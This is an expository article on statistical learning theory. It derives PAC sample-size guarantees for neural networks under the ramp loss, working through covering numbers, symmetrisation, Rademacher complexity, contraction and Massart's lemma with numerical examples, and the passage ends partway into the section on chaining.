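# How covering-number bounds give PAC sample-size guarantees for neural networks under ramp loss

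## What is guaranteed, and the three notions it rests on

Statistical learning theory studies how much data a learner needs before good performance on the training examples carries over to new ones. For neural networks, a basic question is how many labelled examples are needed for the network that fits them best to be nearly the best in its class. One long-standing answer uses covering numbers, which count how many functions are needed to approximate every function in a class to a given accuracy. A theorem converts that count into a training-set size. Stating the theorem requires a definition of "nearly the best", a loss function that suits the proof, and a measure of distance between networks.

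### Risk and agnostic PAC learning

Take classification with two labels, +1 and −1. An unknown distribution D produces pairs (x, y) of an input and its label, and the learner receives a sample S of m independent pairs. The hypothesis class F is the set of functions the learner may choose from, here all the functions that a network of fixed design can compute as its weights vary. Each f in F returns a real number, and the sign of that number is the prediction. A loss ℓ scores each prediction between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). The risk of f is its expected loss on new data, and the empirical risk is its average loss on the sample:

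R(f) = E[ℓ(f, x, y)], with (x, y) from D

R̂(f) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(f, xᵢ, yᵢ), over the m pairs in S

An empirical risk minimiser (ERM) returns a function f̂ in F with the lowest R̂. The excess risk of f̂ is R(f̂) minus the infimum of R over F, which is the lowest risk the class can reach or approach. Kandasamy observes in *Statistical Learning Theory*, course notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, that many modern learning algorithms implement ERM, often with an added penalty on complexity. For neural networks, ERM is an idealisation because gradient descent may not reach the minimum.

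The guarantee itself has the name agnostic PAC learning, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A class F is agnostic PAC learnable if there are a learner A and a function m(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution D and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, a sample S of m(ε, δ) independent pairs gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(A(S)) ≤ inf R(f) + ε, with the infimum over all f in F.

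Here ε is the required accuracy ("approximately") and δ is the allowed probability of failure ("probably"), which is needed because the sample may be unrepresentative. "Agnostic" means that F doesn't have to contain a function with zero error. If the best network of the given design errs on a fifth of all inputs, the learner's error rate only has to come within ε of one fifth. The sample size may depend on F, ε and δ but not on D, so it must suffice for the worst-case distribution. The sample complexity of F is the smallest sample size m(ε, δ) that suffices for some learner. Any sample size that works for ERM is therefore an upper bound on the sample complexity, though perhaps a loose one.

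Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2023), in *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning*, derive this guarantee from covering numbers in full. Their printed definition mistakenly puts the learner's output A(S) on both sides of the inequality, so every learner would satisfy it. The theorem they prove has the infimum over f, as above.

### The ramp loss

The obvious loss for classification is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The proof uses a softened version of it. Write u = y · f(x) for the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right and large when the network is right by a wide distance. For a chosen margin γ > 0, the ramp loss is

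- 1 if u ≤ 0,
- 1 − u/γ if 0 < u < γ,
- 0 if u ≥ γ.

*Margin based generalization bounds*, a set of lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, calls the same formula the "margin loss". *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) instead treats the margin loss as a separate, harsher loss, and uses "ramp loss" for the one that penalises margins between 0 and γ in proportion to how far they fall short of γ. With more than two classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, as in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017).

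Suppose γ = 0.5 and a network has margins −0.2, 0.1 and 0.8 on three examples.

| Margin | 0-1 loss | Ramp loss | Margin below γ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The ordering in the last row holds for any network and any data, because it holds at each point. A wrong prediction costs 1 under either loss, and a ramp loss above 0 occurs only where the margin is below γ. So the ramp risk is at least the error rate and at most the share of points with margin below γ. For the learner's choice f̂ this gives

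error rate of f̂ ≤ R(f̂) ≤ inf R(f) + ε,

where R is the ramp risk. The comparison on the right is with the best ramp risk in the class, which may lie well above the best error rate. The sigmoid networks that Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani study in the 2023 paper have outputs between −1/2 and 1/2. At γ = 1 even a network of that kind that classifies every input correctly has a ramp risk of at least 1/2, and the guarantee is then worth no more than a coin toss. A smaller γ lowers the loss but makes the ramp steeper, and the sample-size bound gets worse as the ramp gets steeper.

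The proof uses two properties of the ramp loss. The loss stays between 0 and 1, so changing one example changes the average over m examples by at most 1/m, and the average approaches its expected value at a known rate as m grows. The loss is also Lipschitz with constant 1/γ, meaning that a change of t in the network's output changes the loss by at most t/γ. Two networks with nearly equal outputs therefore have nearly equal losses.

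The 0-1 loss is also bounded, but it lacks the second property. If one network outputs 0.001 on a positive example and another outputs −0.001, their outputs differ by 0.002 but their 0-1 losses differ by 1. The losses differ by 1 however close the outputs are, as long as they have opposite signs, so closeness between two real-valued functions does not guarantee similar error rates. Kandasamy lists this among the limitations of the covering argument. With γ = 0.5, the ramp losses for the same two outputs are 0.998 and 1.

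The jump also makes the 0-1 loss hard to minimise, which is why people replace it with a convex substitute in practice (*Learning theory from first principles*, lecture notes from the École normale supérieure in Paris). The ramp loss has no jump, but it is not convex either, and it is used more for proving results about networks than for training them.

### Covers on a sample

Given a set A with a distance on it, a ν-cover of A is a subset C such that every member of A lies within ν of some member of C. The covering number N(ν, A) is the size of the smallest ν-cover. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) describes how, at any fixed precision, even an infinite class of functions reduces to a finite set. The radius ν is separate from the accuracy ε of the learning guarantee, although many papers use ε for both.

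To apply this to functions one needs a distance between them, and the usual choice compares them only on a sample. Fix inputs x₁, …, x_m and represent each f by its list of outputs (f(x₁), …, f(x_m)). Two distances are in common use. The averaged or ℓ2 distance is the root mean square of the differences, and the worst-point or ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference:

d₂(f, g) = √( (1/m) · Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² )

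d∞(f, g) = max |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|

No term in the average exceeds the largest one, so d₂ ≤ d∞. Every worst-point cover is therefore also an averaged cover of the same radius, and the averaged covering number is at most the worst-point one. The two distances can differ widely. For example, two functions that agree on 99 of 100 inputs and differ by 1 on the last are at averaged distance 0.1 and worst-point distance 1. Bartlett and colleagues leave out the division by m, so a radius in their covering bounds is √m times the corresponding radius here.

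The uniform covering number N_U(ν, F, m) is the largest covering number of F over all samples of m inputs. Taking the largest makes it independent of D, as the PAC definition requires. For current transformer models, *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) instead uses the inputs in the given sample.

For example, let F be the functions x → ax with slope a in [0, 1], on inputs in [0, 1], and let ν = 0.1. The five slopes 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form a cover for any sample, because every a is within 0.1 of one of these slopes c, and so |ax − cx| ≤ |a − c| ≤ 0.1 at every input. Four slopes are too few. On a sample of inputs close to 1, each function in the cover covers an interval of slopes barely longer than 0.2, so four cannot cover all of [0, 1]. Therefore N_U(0.1, F, m) = 5 in both distances. For general ν, the number is 1/(2ν), rounded up.

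For almost the same class, *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani, 2022) states a bound of 2/ν², which is 200 at this radius. The looseness matters little because the theorems use only the logarithm of the covering number (the metric entropy), and ln 200 is 5.3 against 1.6 for ln 5. The paper considers this class because applying the single function y → 1/y to its outputs makes the covering number unbounded. The function 1/y is arbitrarily steep near zero, so it can send outputs that were close together to values that are far apart. The 0-1 loss does the same at its jump, but the ramp loss does not because its slope is bounded.

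In the example, one cover worked for all inputs, but this is impossible for networks with unbounded weights. Take x → s(ax), where s is the sigmoid function shifted to run from −1/2 to 1/2, the inputs lie in [0, 1] and a is any real number. However steep two of these functions are, if one slope is many times the other, there is an input near zero where the flatter function is still close to 0 and the steeper one has almost reached 1/2. No finite set of them is therefore close to all the rest on the whole interval. On m fixed inputs, however, each output only rises from −1/2 to 1/2 as a increases, so the total change across the m outputs is at most m, and about m/(2ν) functions make a cover. With m = 1,000 and ν = 0.1, that is 5,000 functions, with logarithm 8.5. This is why covers are defined on samples, and why m appears in N_U(ν, F, m).

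### The finite class as a model

If F is finite, the argument is short and needs no cover. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded quantities is far from its mean. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a single function f fixed before the data arrive, the probability that |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ t is at most 2·exp(−2mt²).

ERM does not fix its function in advance. It searches the class for whatever looks good on the sample, and among many functions some will look good by luck. The remedy is to control all of them together. By the union bound, the probability that at least one function in F has a gap of t or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2|F|·exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every f in F at once,

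|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ √( ln(2|F|/δ) / (2m) ).

Closeness of training and expected loss for the whole class at once is uniform convergence. It passes to ERM at the price of a factor of two: f̂ may look better than it is by t, and its best rival may look worse than it is by t. Setting t = ε/2 yields

m ≥ 2·ln(2|F|/δ) / ε²,

which is of order (ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/ε². For a thousand functions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 2,120 examples. A million functions need 3,501. The size of the class enters through its logarithm and so costs little, while halving ε quadruples the sample. The square on ε is a cost of the agnostic setting. If some function in the class makes no errors at all, a shorter argument in lecture notes from ENS Lyon gives m ≥ ln(|F|/δ)/ε under the 0-1 loss, or 100 examples for the same thousand functions.

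In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David present the finite-class result directly after the theorem that uniform convergence is sufficient for learning. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), every agnostic PAC learnable class in binary classification has uniform convergence, but in more general learning problems a class can be learnable without it.

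A network with w weights, each stored in 32 bits, belongs to a finite class of at most 2^(32w) functions, so ln|F| is at most about 22w. At ε = 0.1, the bound then requires roughly 4,400 examples per weight. Covers can improve on this because many weight settings compute nearly the same function, and covers do not depend on the number format.

For the class x → ax, a cover can take the place of F. With γ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, uniform convergence to within 0.05 is enough. Of this, 0.025 is for the gap between the empirical risk and the risk of the cover functions, and 0.0125 each is for replacing f by its nearest cover function in the empirical risk and in the risk. Since the ramp has slope 2, a loss difference of 0.0125 corresponds to an output difference of 0.00625, and 80 slopes cover the class at that radius. The union bound over these 80 functions then requires 2·80·exp(−2m·0.025²)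 ≤ 0.05, which holds for m ≥ 6,457. This is a toy class that never predicts the negative label, but it is infinite and the guarantee is complete. Kandasamy uses the same three-part split for linear regression.

The shortcut fails for the sigmoid functions above, and for networks in general, because their covers depend on the sample. The functions in the cover are therefore not fixed before the data arrive, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them. The general proof has to handle this dependence.

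### The steps of the proof

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani reach the following bound in the 2023 paper. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for any scale α between 0 and 1/2, ERM under the ramp loss satisfies

R(f̂) ≤ inf R(f) + 16α + (24/√m)·√(ln N_U(γα, F, m)) + 6·√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)),

with covers in the averaged distance. The last two terms have the shape of the finite-class bound, with the covering number in place of |F|, and 16α is the cost of approximating. The proof runs as follows.

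1. Bound the uniform covering number of the network's outputs. This is the only step that depends on the design of the network.
2. Pass from outputs to losses. Because the ramp has slope 1/γ, a cover of the outputs at radius γν gives a cover of the ramp losses at radius ν.
3. Bound the expected value of the largest gap between risk and empirical risk over the class. A second sample replaces the unknown distribution, and random plus and minus signs then replace the second sample, which gets around the dependence of the cover on the data.
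4. Bound the resulting quantity, the Rademacher complexity, by an integral of √(ln N_U) over all scales from α upwards.
5. Show that the gap on the sample at hand is close to its expected value. This uses the boundedness of the loss and produces the term in δ.
6. Convert uniform convergence into a bound on the excess risk of ERM, at the cost of a factor of two.
7. Choose α proportional to ε and solve for m. The covering number itself depends on m, so a solution for every ε requires ln N_U to grow more slowly than m.

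## Ramp loss and symmetrisation: from covered outputs to random signs

Covering-number bounds usually apply to a network's outputs, but the learning guarantee is about its losses under an unknown distribution. A lemma first converts covers of outputs into covers of losses. Symmetrisation then replaces the unknown distribution with random plus and minus signs attached to the sample.

### From outputs to losses

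Write r(u) for the ramp loss at margin u. Then r(u) = 1 − c(u)/γ, where c(u) is u clipped to the interval from 0 to γ. Clipping two numbers to the same interval never moves them further apart, so

|r(u) − r(u′)| ≤ |u − u′|/γ.

Take two networks f and f′ and one labelled example (x, y). Their margins are y·f(x) and y·f′(x). Since y is +1 or −1, the margins differ by exactly as much as the outputs do, and the losses differ by at most |f(x) − f′(x)|/γ. Squaring this, averaging over the m examples and taking the root shows that the averaged distance between the two lists of losses is at most d₂(f, f′)/γ. Now let f′ be the nearest member to f of a cover of F at radius γν. The distance between the losses is then at most ν. So if F_γ denotes the class of ramp losses of networks in F, the losses of the cover functions form a cover of F_γ at radius ν, and

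N_U(ν, F_γ, m) ≤ N_U(γν, F, m).

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani prove this transfer lemma in their 2023 paper. The same argument, with the largest difference in place of the average, proves it for the worst-point distance. The bound doesn't depend on the labels, so one cover of the outputs works for every labelling of the inputs. With γ = 0.5, getting a cover of the losses at radius 0.1 from the lemma requires a cover of the outputs at radius 0.05. For the functions x → ax, that takes ten slopes, compared with five for a cover of the outputs at radius 0.1.

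How much a small margin γ increases the bound depends on how fast the covering number grows as the radius ν shrinks. In bounds that count parameters, the covering number grows roughly like (C/ν)^w for a network with w weights and some constant C. Replacing ν by γν then adds w·ln(1/γ) to the metric entropy (the log of the covering number), which is 2.3 per weight at γ = 0.1. In bounds based on the norms of the weights, the metric entropy can grow like 1/ν², so the same replacement multiplies it by 1/γ², or 100 at γ = 0.1.

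The lemma can be wasteful because the ramp is flat outside the interval from 0 to γ. At γ = 0.5, outputs of 5 and 50 on a positive example both have loss 0, yet they are 45 apart. Clipping every output to the interval from −γ to γ avoids part of this waste. It leaves all the ramp losses unchanged, so it is enough to cover the clipped networks.

### More than two classes

With k classes, a network returns a vector v of k scores. In symbols, its margin on an example of class y is

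M(v, y) = v_y − max v_j, with the maximum over the classes j other than y.

Bartlett and colleagues show that this margin changes by at most twice the largest change in any single score. Take two score vectors v and v′, named so that v has the larger margin, and let i be the highest-scoring rival of y under v′. Then M(v′, y) = v′_y − v′_i. Also M(v, y) ≤ v_y − v_i, because the best rival under v scores at least v_i. Subtracting gives

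M(v, y) − M(v′, y) ≤ (v_y − v′_y) + (v′_i − v_i) ≤ 2·max |v_j − v′_j|.

No single score changes by more than the Euclidean distance between the two vectors, so the ramp loss changes by at most 2/γ times that distance. The rest of the binary proof goes through. In the 2022 paper Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani obtain

N_U(ν, F_γ, m) ≤ N_U(γν/2, F, m),

where the distance between two networks is now the root mean square of the Euclidean distances between their score vectors.

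The factor of 2 in the radius γν/2 is slightly larger than Euclidean distance requires. The bound on the change in margin involves only two scores, and the sum of two changes is at most √2 times their Euclidean length, so a radius of γν/√2 is small enough. Moving from scores (2, 1, 0) to (1.9, 1.1, 0) attains this factor of √2, since the margin of the top class falls by 0.2 and the Euclidean distance is about 0.141. Where the metric entropy grows like 1/ν², replacing 2 with √2 halves it.

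Neither constant depends on the number of classes, but the size of the cover can. One way to cover a network with k scores is to cover each score separately, at a radius smaller by a factor of √k, and combine the covers, which adds their metric entropies. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani do this for several of the bounds they compare. With ten classes, γ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, each score needs a cover at radius 0.0079, compared with 0.05 for the single output of a binary classifier. Bartlett and colleagues cover the whole score vector at once, and their bound has no explicit dependence on the number of classes.

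### Rademacher complexity

Write z = (x, y) for a labelled example, and let G be a class of functions of z with values between 0 and 1. In this proof G is F_γ. Rademacher signs σ₁, …, σ_m are independent random variables, each equal to +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. The empirical Rademacher complexity of G on a sample S is

Rad_S(G) = E_σ [ sup (1/m) · Σ σᵢ g(zᵢ) ], with the supremum over g in G.

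In this definition, the sample is fixed and the average is only over the signs. For each draw of signs, the supremum is large if some function in the class has high losses where the sign is plus and low losses where it is minus. The complexity is large if this happens for most draws. The expected complexity Rad_m(G) is the average of Rad_S(G) over samples of size m.

Two examples give only four sign patterns, so we can write out the whole calculation. Each entry below is the supremum for one pattern.

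| Losses that functions in G have on the two examples | + + | + − | − + | − − | Rad_S(G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| all four patterns of 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A single function has complexity 0 because the random signs average out. A class that realises every pattern of 0s and 1s has complexity 1/2 for any m, which is the maximum for losses between 0 and 1.

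Conventions differ. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) uses a factor 2/m in place of 1/m and takes the absolute value of the sum, which changes the constants in its theorems. Taking the absolute value while keeping the factor 1/m would raise the first row of the table from 0 to 0.5. The definition in Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022) omits the 1/m and draws the signs from 0 and 1, evidently by mistake, since the theorem that follows requires the form given here.

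### Symmetrisation, line by line

For a function g, let E g be its expected value under D and Ê_S g its average on the sample S. The quantity to control is the largest amount by which any function in the class looks better on the sample than it is:

Φ(S) = sup (E g − Ê_S g), over g in G.

Symmetrisation is the proof that, on average over samples, Φ(S) is at most 2·Rad_m(G). It has four steps.

1. Imagine a second sample S′ = (z′₁, …, z′_m), independent of S and drawn from the same distribution. Statisticians call it a ghost sample, because it exists only in the proof. The expected value of a function equals the expected value of its average on S′, so

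   E Φ(S) = E_S sup ( E_S′ [Ê_S′ g] − Ê_S g ).

2. Move the average over S′ outside the supremum. One function chosen for all ghost samples together cannot do better than a function chosen afresh for each, so

   E Φ(S) ≤ E_S,S′ sup (1/m) · Σ ( g(z′ᵢ) − g(zᵢ) ).

3. Insert the signs. Swapping zᵢ with z′ᵢ reverses the sign of the i-th term. It does not change the joint distribution of the 2m examples, which are independent and identically distributed. The right-hand side therefore keeps its value for every fixed choice of signs, and also on average over random signs:

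   E Φ(S) ≤ E_S,S′,σ sup (1/m) · Σ σᵢ ( g(z′ᵢ) − g(zᵢ) ).

4. Split the sum. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, and −σᵢ has the same distribution as σᵢ, so

   E Φ(S) ≤ E sup (1/m) · Σ σᵢ g(z′ᵢ) + E sup (1/m) · Σ σᵢ g(zᵢ) = 2·Rad_m(G).

Exchanging the roles of S and S′ gives the same bound for functions that look worse on the sample than they are.

The swap requires the examples to be independent. Suppose that a data set contains ten copies of each example. Swapping one copy with a fresh example while leaving the other nine in place changes the joint distribution, so the third step fails. A sample of m such examples carries only as much information as m/10 independent ones. The argument up to this point doesn't require boundedness, only that the expected values exist.

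The factor 2 cannot be smaller in general. Let the inputs come from a continuous distribution, and let G contain every function that is 0 on some finite set of points and 1 everywhere else. For any sample, some function in G is 0 on every sample point and has expected value 1, so Φ(S) = 1. These functions also realise every pattern of 0 and 1 on the sample, so the complexity is 1/2 and the inequality holds with equality. The bound can be loose for other classes. If G contains only the constants 0 and 1, the average on the sample always equals the expected value, so Φ(S) = 0, but the complexity is about 0.4/√m, or 0.04 with 100 examples.

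Symmetrisation also lets us use Hoeffding's inequality with covers that depend on the sample. After introducing the random signs, we can hold the sample fixed. The class's loss vectors on that sample and a finite cover of them are then fixed too, and the signs are independent of both. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the signs bounds the complexity in terms of the covering number.

Bartlett and Mendelson also study a version that needs no imagined sample. They split the actual sample in half and take the maximum, over the class, of the difference between a function's average on one half and on the other. The expected value of this maximum is within a constant factor of the Rademacher complexity, up to terms of order 1/√m. Under the 0-1 loss, finding the maximum is equivalent to fitting the data after flipping the labels in one half.

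### From the average sample to the sample at hand

The bound on E Φ(S) is an average over samples, whereas the learner has one sample. McDiarmid's inequality closes the gap. Let h be a function of m independent variables, and suppose that changing the i-th variable alone never changes h by more than cᵢ. Then, for every t > 0, the probability that h exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most

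exp( −2t² / Σ cᵢ² ).

Apply this to Φ(S). The losses lie between 0 and 1, so replacing one example changes every average Ê_S g by at most 1/m, and it changes the supremum by no more than that. With cᵢ = 1/m the probability is exp(−2mt²), which is what Hoeffding's inequality gives, in one direction, for a single function fixed in advance. Taking the supremum over an infinite class costs nothing at this step. The whole cost of the class is in the expected value. Setting the probability equal to δ/2 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

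Φ(S) ≤ 2·Rad_m(G) + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

Rad_m(G) still depends on the unknown distribution. The complexity on the sample at hand, Rad_S(G), does not, and replacing one example changes it too by at most 1/m. A further application of McDiarmid's inequality therefore shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, Rad_m(G) exceeds Rad_S(G) by at most the same square root. The complexity enters the bound doubled, so this adds two more square roots to the one already there. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every f in F at once,

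R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2·Rad_S(F_γ) + 3·√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

Here R and R̂ are the ramp risk and the empirical ramp risk. Bartlett and colleagues use the bound in this form. Their statement has ln(1/δ), but their proof has ln(2/δ), which is correct because the failure probability δ is split between two events.

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.041. Lowering δ to one in a million only doubles it, to 0.081. This term requires a bounded loss, which is one reason for using the ramp loss. Under cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, a single badly misclassified example can change the average by any amount, so this form of McDiarmid's inequality gives no bound.

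The argument also needs a measurability condition that textbooks usually pass over. A supremum over uncountably many functions need not be a measurable function of the sample, and without measurability its expected value is undefined. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) gives sufficient conditions as part of a computer-checked proof. The main one is that the functions depend continuously on a parameter from a space with a countable dense subset. Networks with continuous activation functions meet this condition because their outputs vary continuously with their weights.

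If a bound on Rad_S(G) holds for every sample, it also holds for the average Rad_m(G), and the second use of McDiarmid's inequality is unnecessary. Uniform covering numbers give such bounds, because N_U is the largest value over all samples. The last term can then shrink to √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), which is 0.012 instead of 0.041 in the example above. The sample-dependent form is worth its larger last term when the complexity on the actual data is well below the worst case, for instance when the inputs are small or close together.

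In principle, one could estimate the complexity Rad_m(G) directly, without covers. Bartlett and Mendelson show that a single random draw of signs is enough for a good estimate. For losses between 0 and 1, by McDiarmid's inequality, the supremum for one draw is within t of Rad_m(G) with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−mt²/2). With 10,000 examples, it is within 0.03 about 98% of the time. But computing the supremum means finding the function in the class that best matches the random signs, which they note is hard for the classes of practical interest. For networks, one therefore has to bound the complexity from above.

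### Contraction, the other way to remove the loss

The transfer lemma removes the ramp loss inside the covering number. The contraction lemma removes it earlier, from the Rademacher complexity itself. Let φ₁, …, φ_m be functions of one real variable, each Lipschitz with constant L. Then

E_σ sup Σ σᵢ φᵢ(f(xᵢ)) ≤ L · E_σ sup Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ), with both suprema over f in F.

The lemma often carries Michel Talagrand's name, and Bartlett and Mendelson credit their version to the 1991 book by Ledoux and Talagrand. The proof replaces one φᵢ at a time. Fix every sign except σ₁, and let A(f) be the sum of the other terms. Averaging over σ₁ = ±1 gives half the supremum, over pairs f and f′, of

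A(f) + A(f′) + φ₁(f(x₁)) − φ₁(f′(x₁)).

The difference of the last two terms is at most L·|f(x₁) − f′(x₁)|. Exchanging f and f′ leaves A(f) + A(f′) unchanged, so we can drop the absolute value. This leaves the same average with L·f(x₁) in place of φ₁(f(x₁)). Repeating this for the other m − 1 terms proves the lemma.

Applying it to the ramp loss with φᵢ(t) = r(yᵢ t), which has Lipschitz constant 1/γ, gives Rad_S(F_γ) ≤ Rad_S(F)/γ. As in the transfer lemma, the bound does not involve the labels, and the margin enters as a factor 1/γ.

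The version of the contraction lemma with absolute values is weaker. Its constant is 2L, and it requires φ(0) = 0, but the ramp loss is 1 at margin 0. Bartlett and Mendelson therefore subtract the loss at output 0 before applying the lemma. The shifted loss can range from −1 to 1, so changing one example can move an average by 2/m, and the confidence term in their bound is √(8·ln(2/δ)/m). This is a third larger than the 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) above, even though their bound keeps the expected complexity instead of replacing it with the empirical one.

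For the slope class x → ax, with a and x between 0 and 1, contraction yields a complete bound in a few lines. Let T = (1/m)·Σ σᵢ xᵢ. The supremum of aT over a in [0, 1] is the larger of 0 and T, and its average is E|T|/2, which is at most 1/(2√m). With γ = 0.5, the ramp losses have complexity at most 1/√m on every sample. The bound for all samples then applies, and allowing δ/2 for each direction gives

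|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ 2/√m + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

At δ = 0.05 the right-hand side falls to 0.05 at 4,511 examples. The direct argument with a cover of 80 slopes needed 6,457.

A similar calculation works in any number of dimensions. *Generalization*, a 2024 chapter of course notes on the theory of neural networks, treats linear functions x → w·x whose weight vector has length at most B, on inputs of length at most b. Their complexity is at most Bb/√m, so contraction gives

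R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2Bb/(γ√m) + 3·√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

With B = b = 1, γ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, the two added terms add up to 0.08. The bound does not depend on the number of weights, so it is the same for ten inputs or ten million. The inequality printed in the chapter has risk and empirical risk swapped, but the proof covers both directions.

The contraction lemma as stated applies to functions with a single output. For networks with k scores, Bartlett and Mendelson prove a version with Gaussian variables in place of the signs, in which the complexities of the k scores add up.

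### The origins of the argument

The comparison with a second sample goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. Their 1971 paper, *On the uniform convergence of relative frequencies of events to their probabilities*, dealt with classes of events, or equivalently two-valued functions. Such a class can label a finite sample in only finitely many ways, so they could count labellings, whereas a real-valued class requires a cover. Bartlett and Mendelson describe their symmetrisation as a close analogue of the first step in proofs of this type. David Pollard's 1984 book *Convergence of Stochastic Processes* combined random signs with covering numbers for classes of real-valued functions.

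Counting labellings ignores how confidently a network classifies its training examples, and it gives bounds that grow with the number of weights. In a 1996 conference paper and a fuller 1998 journal article, Peter Bartlett argued that performance on new data depends more on the size of the weights than on their number. He measured performance on the training set by margins, so the complexity term depended on the magnitude of the weights, through a scale-sensitive version of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension.

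Vladimir Koltchinskii and Dmitry Panchenko, in work that circulated in 2000 and appeared in 2002, proved margin bounds of this type with Rademacher complexity as the penalty. These bounds improved on several earlier results whose penalties were covering numbers or scale-sensitive dimensions. Bartlett and Mendelson give a version for any Lipschitz function, such as the ramp loss, that takes values between 0 and 1 and lies above the 0-1 loss. Their main theorem extends the approach to general bounded losses, including those for problems with many classes.

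Covering numbers nevertheless remained in use for bounding the complexity. Bartlett and colleagues used them this way for deep networks in 2017, starting from the bound above. They listed as an open problem whether one could prove their theorem using Rademacher complexity without covering numbers.

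## Chaining: what the integral over scales adds

After symmetrisation, the sample is fixed, so each function in the class G of ramp losses can be treated as a vector of m numbers. To bound the Rademacher complexity, the proof replaces these vectors with a finite cover and applies a lemma about finite sets. Chaining extends the simplest version of this proof, which uses a cover at one radius, by using covers at many radii. For one important type of class, this reduces the number of examples the proof requires from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

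### Massart's finite-class lemma

Let A be a finite set of N vectors a = (a₁, …, a_m), and suppose that the root mean square of the entries is at most r for each of them. Then

E_σ max (1/m) · Σ σᵢ aᵢ ≤ r · √( 2·ln N / m ), with the maximum over a in A.

To prove this, write X_a for (1/m)·Σ σᵢ aᵢ and take any λ > 0. The exponential function is convex, so exp(λ·E max X_a) is at most E exp(λ·max X_a). The largest of N positive numbers is at most their sum, so this in turn is at most the sum of E exp(λX_a) over the N vectors. Because the signs are independent, E exp(λX_a) is the product of the terms cosh(λaᵢ/m), and cosh(t) ≤ exp(t²/2). Each of the N expected values is therefore at most exp(λ²r²/(2m)). Taking logarithms gives

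E max X_a ≤ (ln N)/λ + λr²/(2m),

and λ = √(2m·ln N)/r yields the lemma, which carries the name of the French statistician Pascal Massart.

The bound grows linearly with the vectors' length r, but only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Chaining depends on the fact that a large number of vectors therefore adds little to the bound if the vectors are short.

We can check the lemma on a class that realises every pattern of 0 and 1 on the sample, which has complexity exactly 1/2. Subtracting 1/2 from every entry makes all entries ±1/2, so r = 1/2, and with N = 2^m the lemma gives a bound of 0.59 for every m. The subtraction does not change the complexity, because it only adds a multiple of Σ σᵢ, which averages to zero. It does not change distances or covering numbers either. From here on, G stands for the shifted losses, which lie between −1/2 and 1/2.

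### One radius

Take a smallest cover of G at radius α in the averaged distance, and let N(α) be its size. For each g in G, let ĝ be the nearest member of the cover. Then

(1/m)·Σ σᵢ g(zᵢ) = (1/m)·Σ σᵢ (g(zᵢ) − ĝ(zᵢ)) + (1/m)·Σ σᵢ ĝ(zᵢ).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the first sum on the right by d₂(g, ĝ), which is at most α, because the signs have root mean square 1. Massart's lemma bounds the second. With r ≤ 1, which holds even without the shift, the result is

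Rad_S(G) ≤ α + √( 2·ln N(α) / m ).

The shifted losses have r ≤ 1/2, which halves the square-root term. A smaller α reduces the first term and increases the second, and the best α makes the two comparable. If the metric entropy ln N(ν) is 1/ν², then with 10,000 examples the best α is 0.084 and the bound is 0.17. Halving this bound takes sixteen times as many examples.

The argument is wasteful because it treats every function in a fine cover as a vector of length up to 1/2. Most of these functions lie very close to others in the cover, and nearby functions match the random signs about equally well.

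An older type of proof also uses one radius, but it applies the union bound directly to probabilities and has no Rademacher complexity. Anthony and Bartlett (2009), in *Neural Network Learning*, a textbook that first appeared in 1999, present a version from a 1998 article by Bartlett. It compares the error rate on new data with the share of training examples whose margin is below γ. The probability that, for some f in F, the error rate exceeds this share by ε or more is at most

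2 · N∞(γ/2, 2m) · exp(−ε²m/8),

where N∞ is the uniform covering number, in the worst-point distance, of the outputs after clipping them to within γ of the decision threshold. The proof draws a ghost sample, swaps examples between the two samples at random, and covers the outputs on all 2m inputs at radius γ/2. If f̂ is the cover function for f, then wherever f makes an error, f̂ has a margin below γ/2, and wherever f̂ has a margin below γ/2, f has a margin below γ. Counting the margins of f̂ below γ/2 therefore gives a number between the two counts for f. Hoeffding's inequality handles each f̂, and the union bound adds up the failures over the cover.

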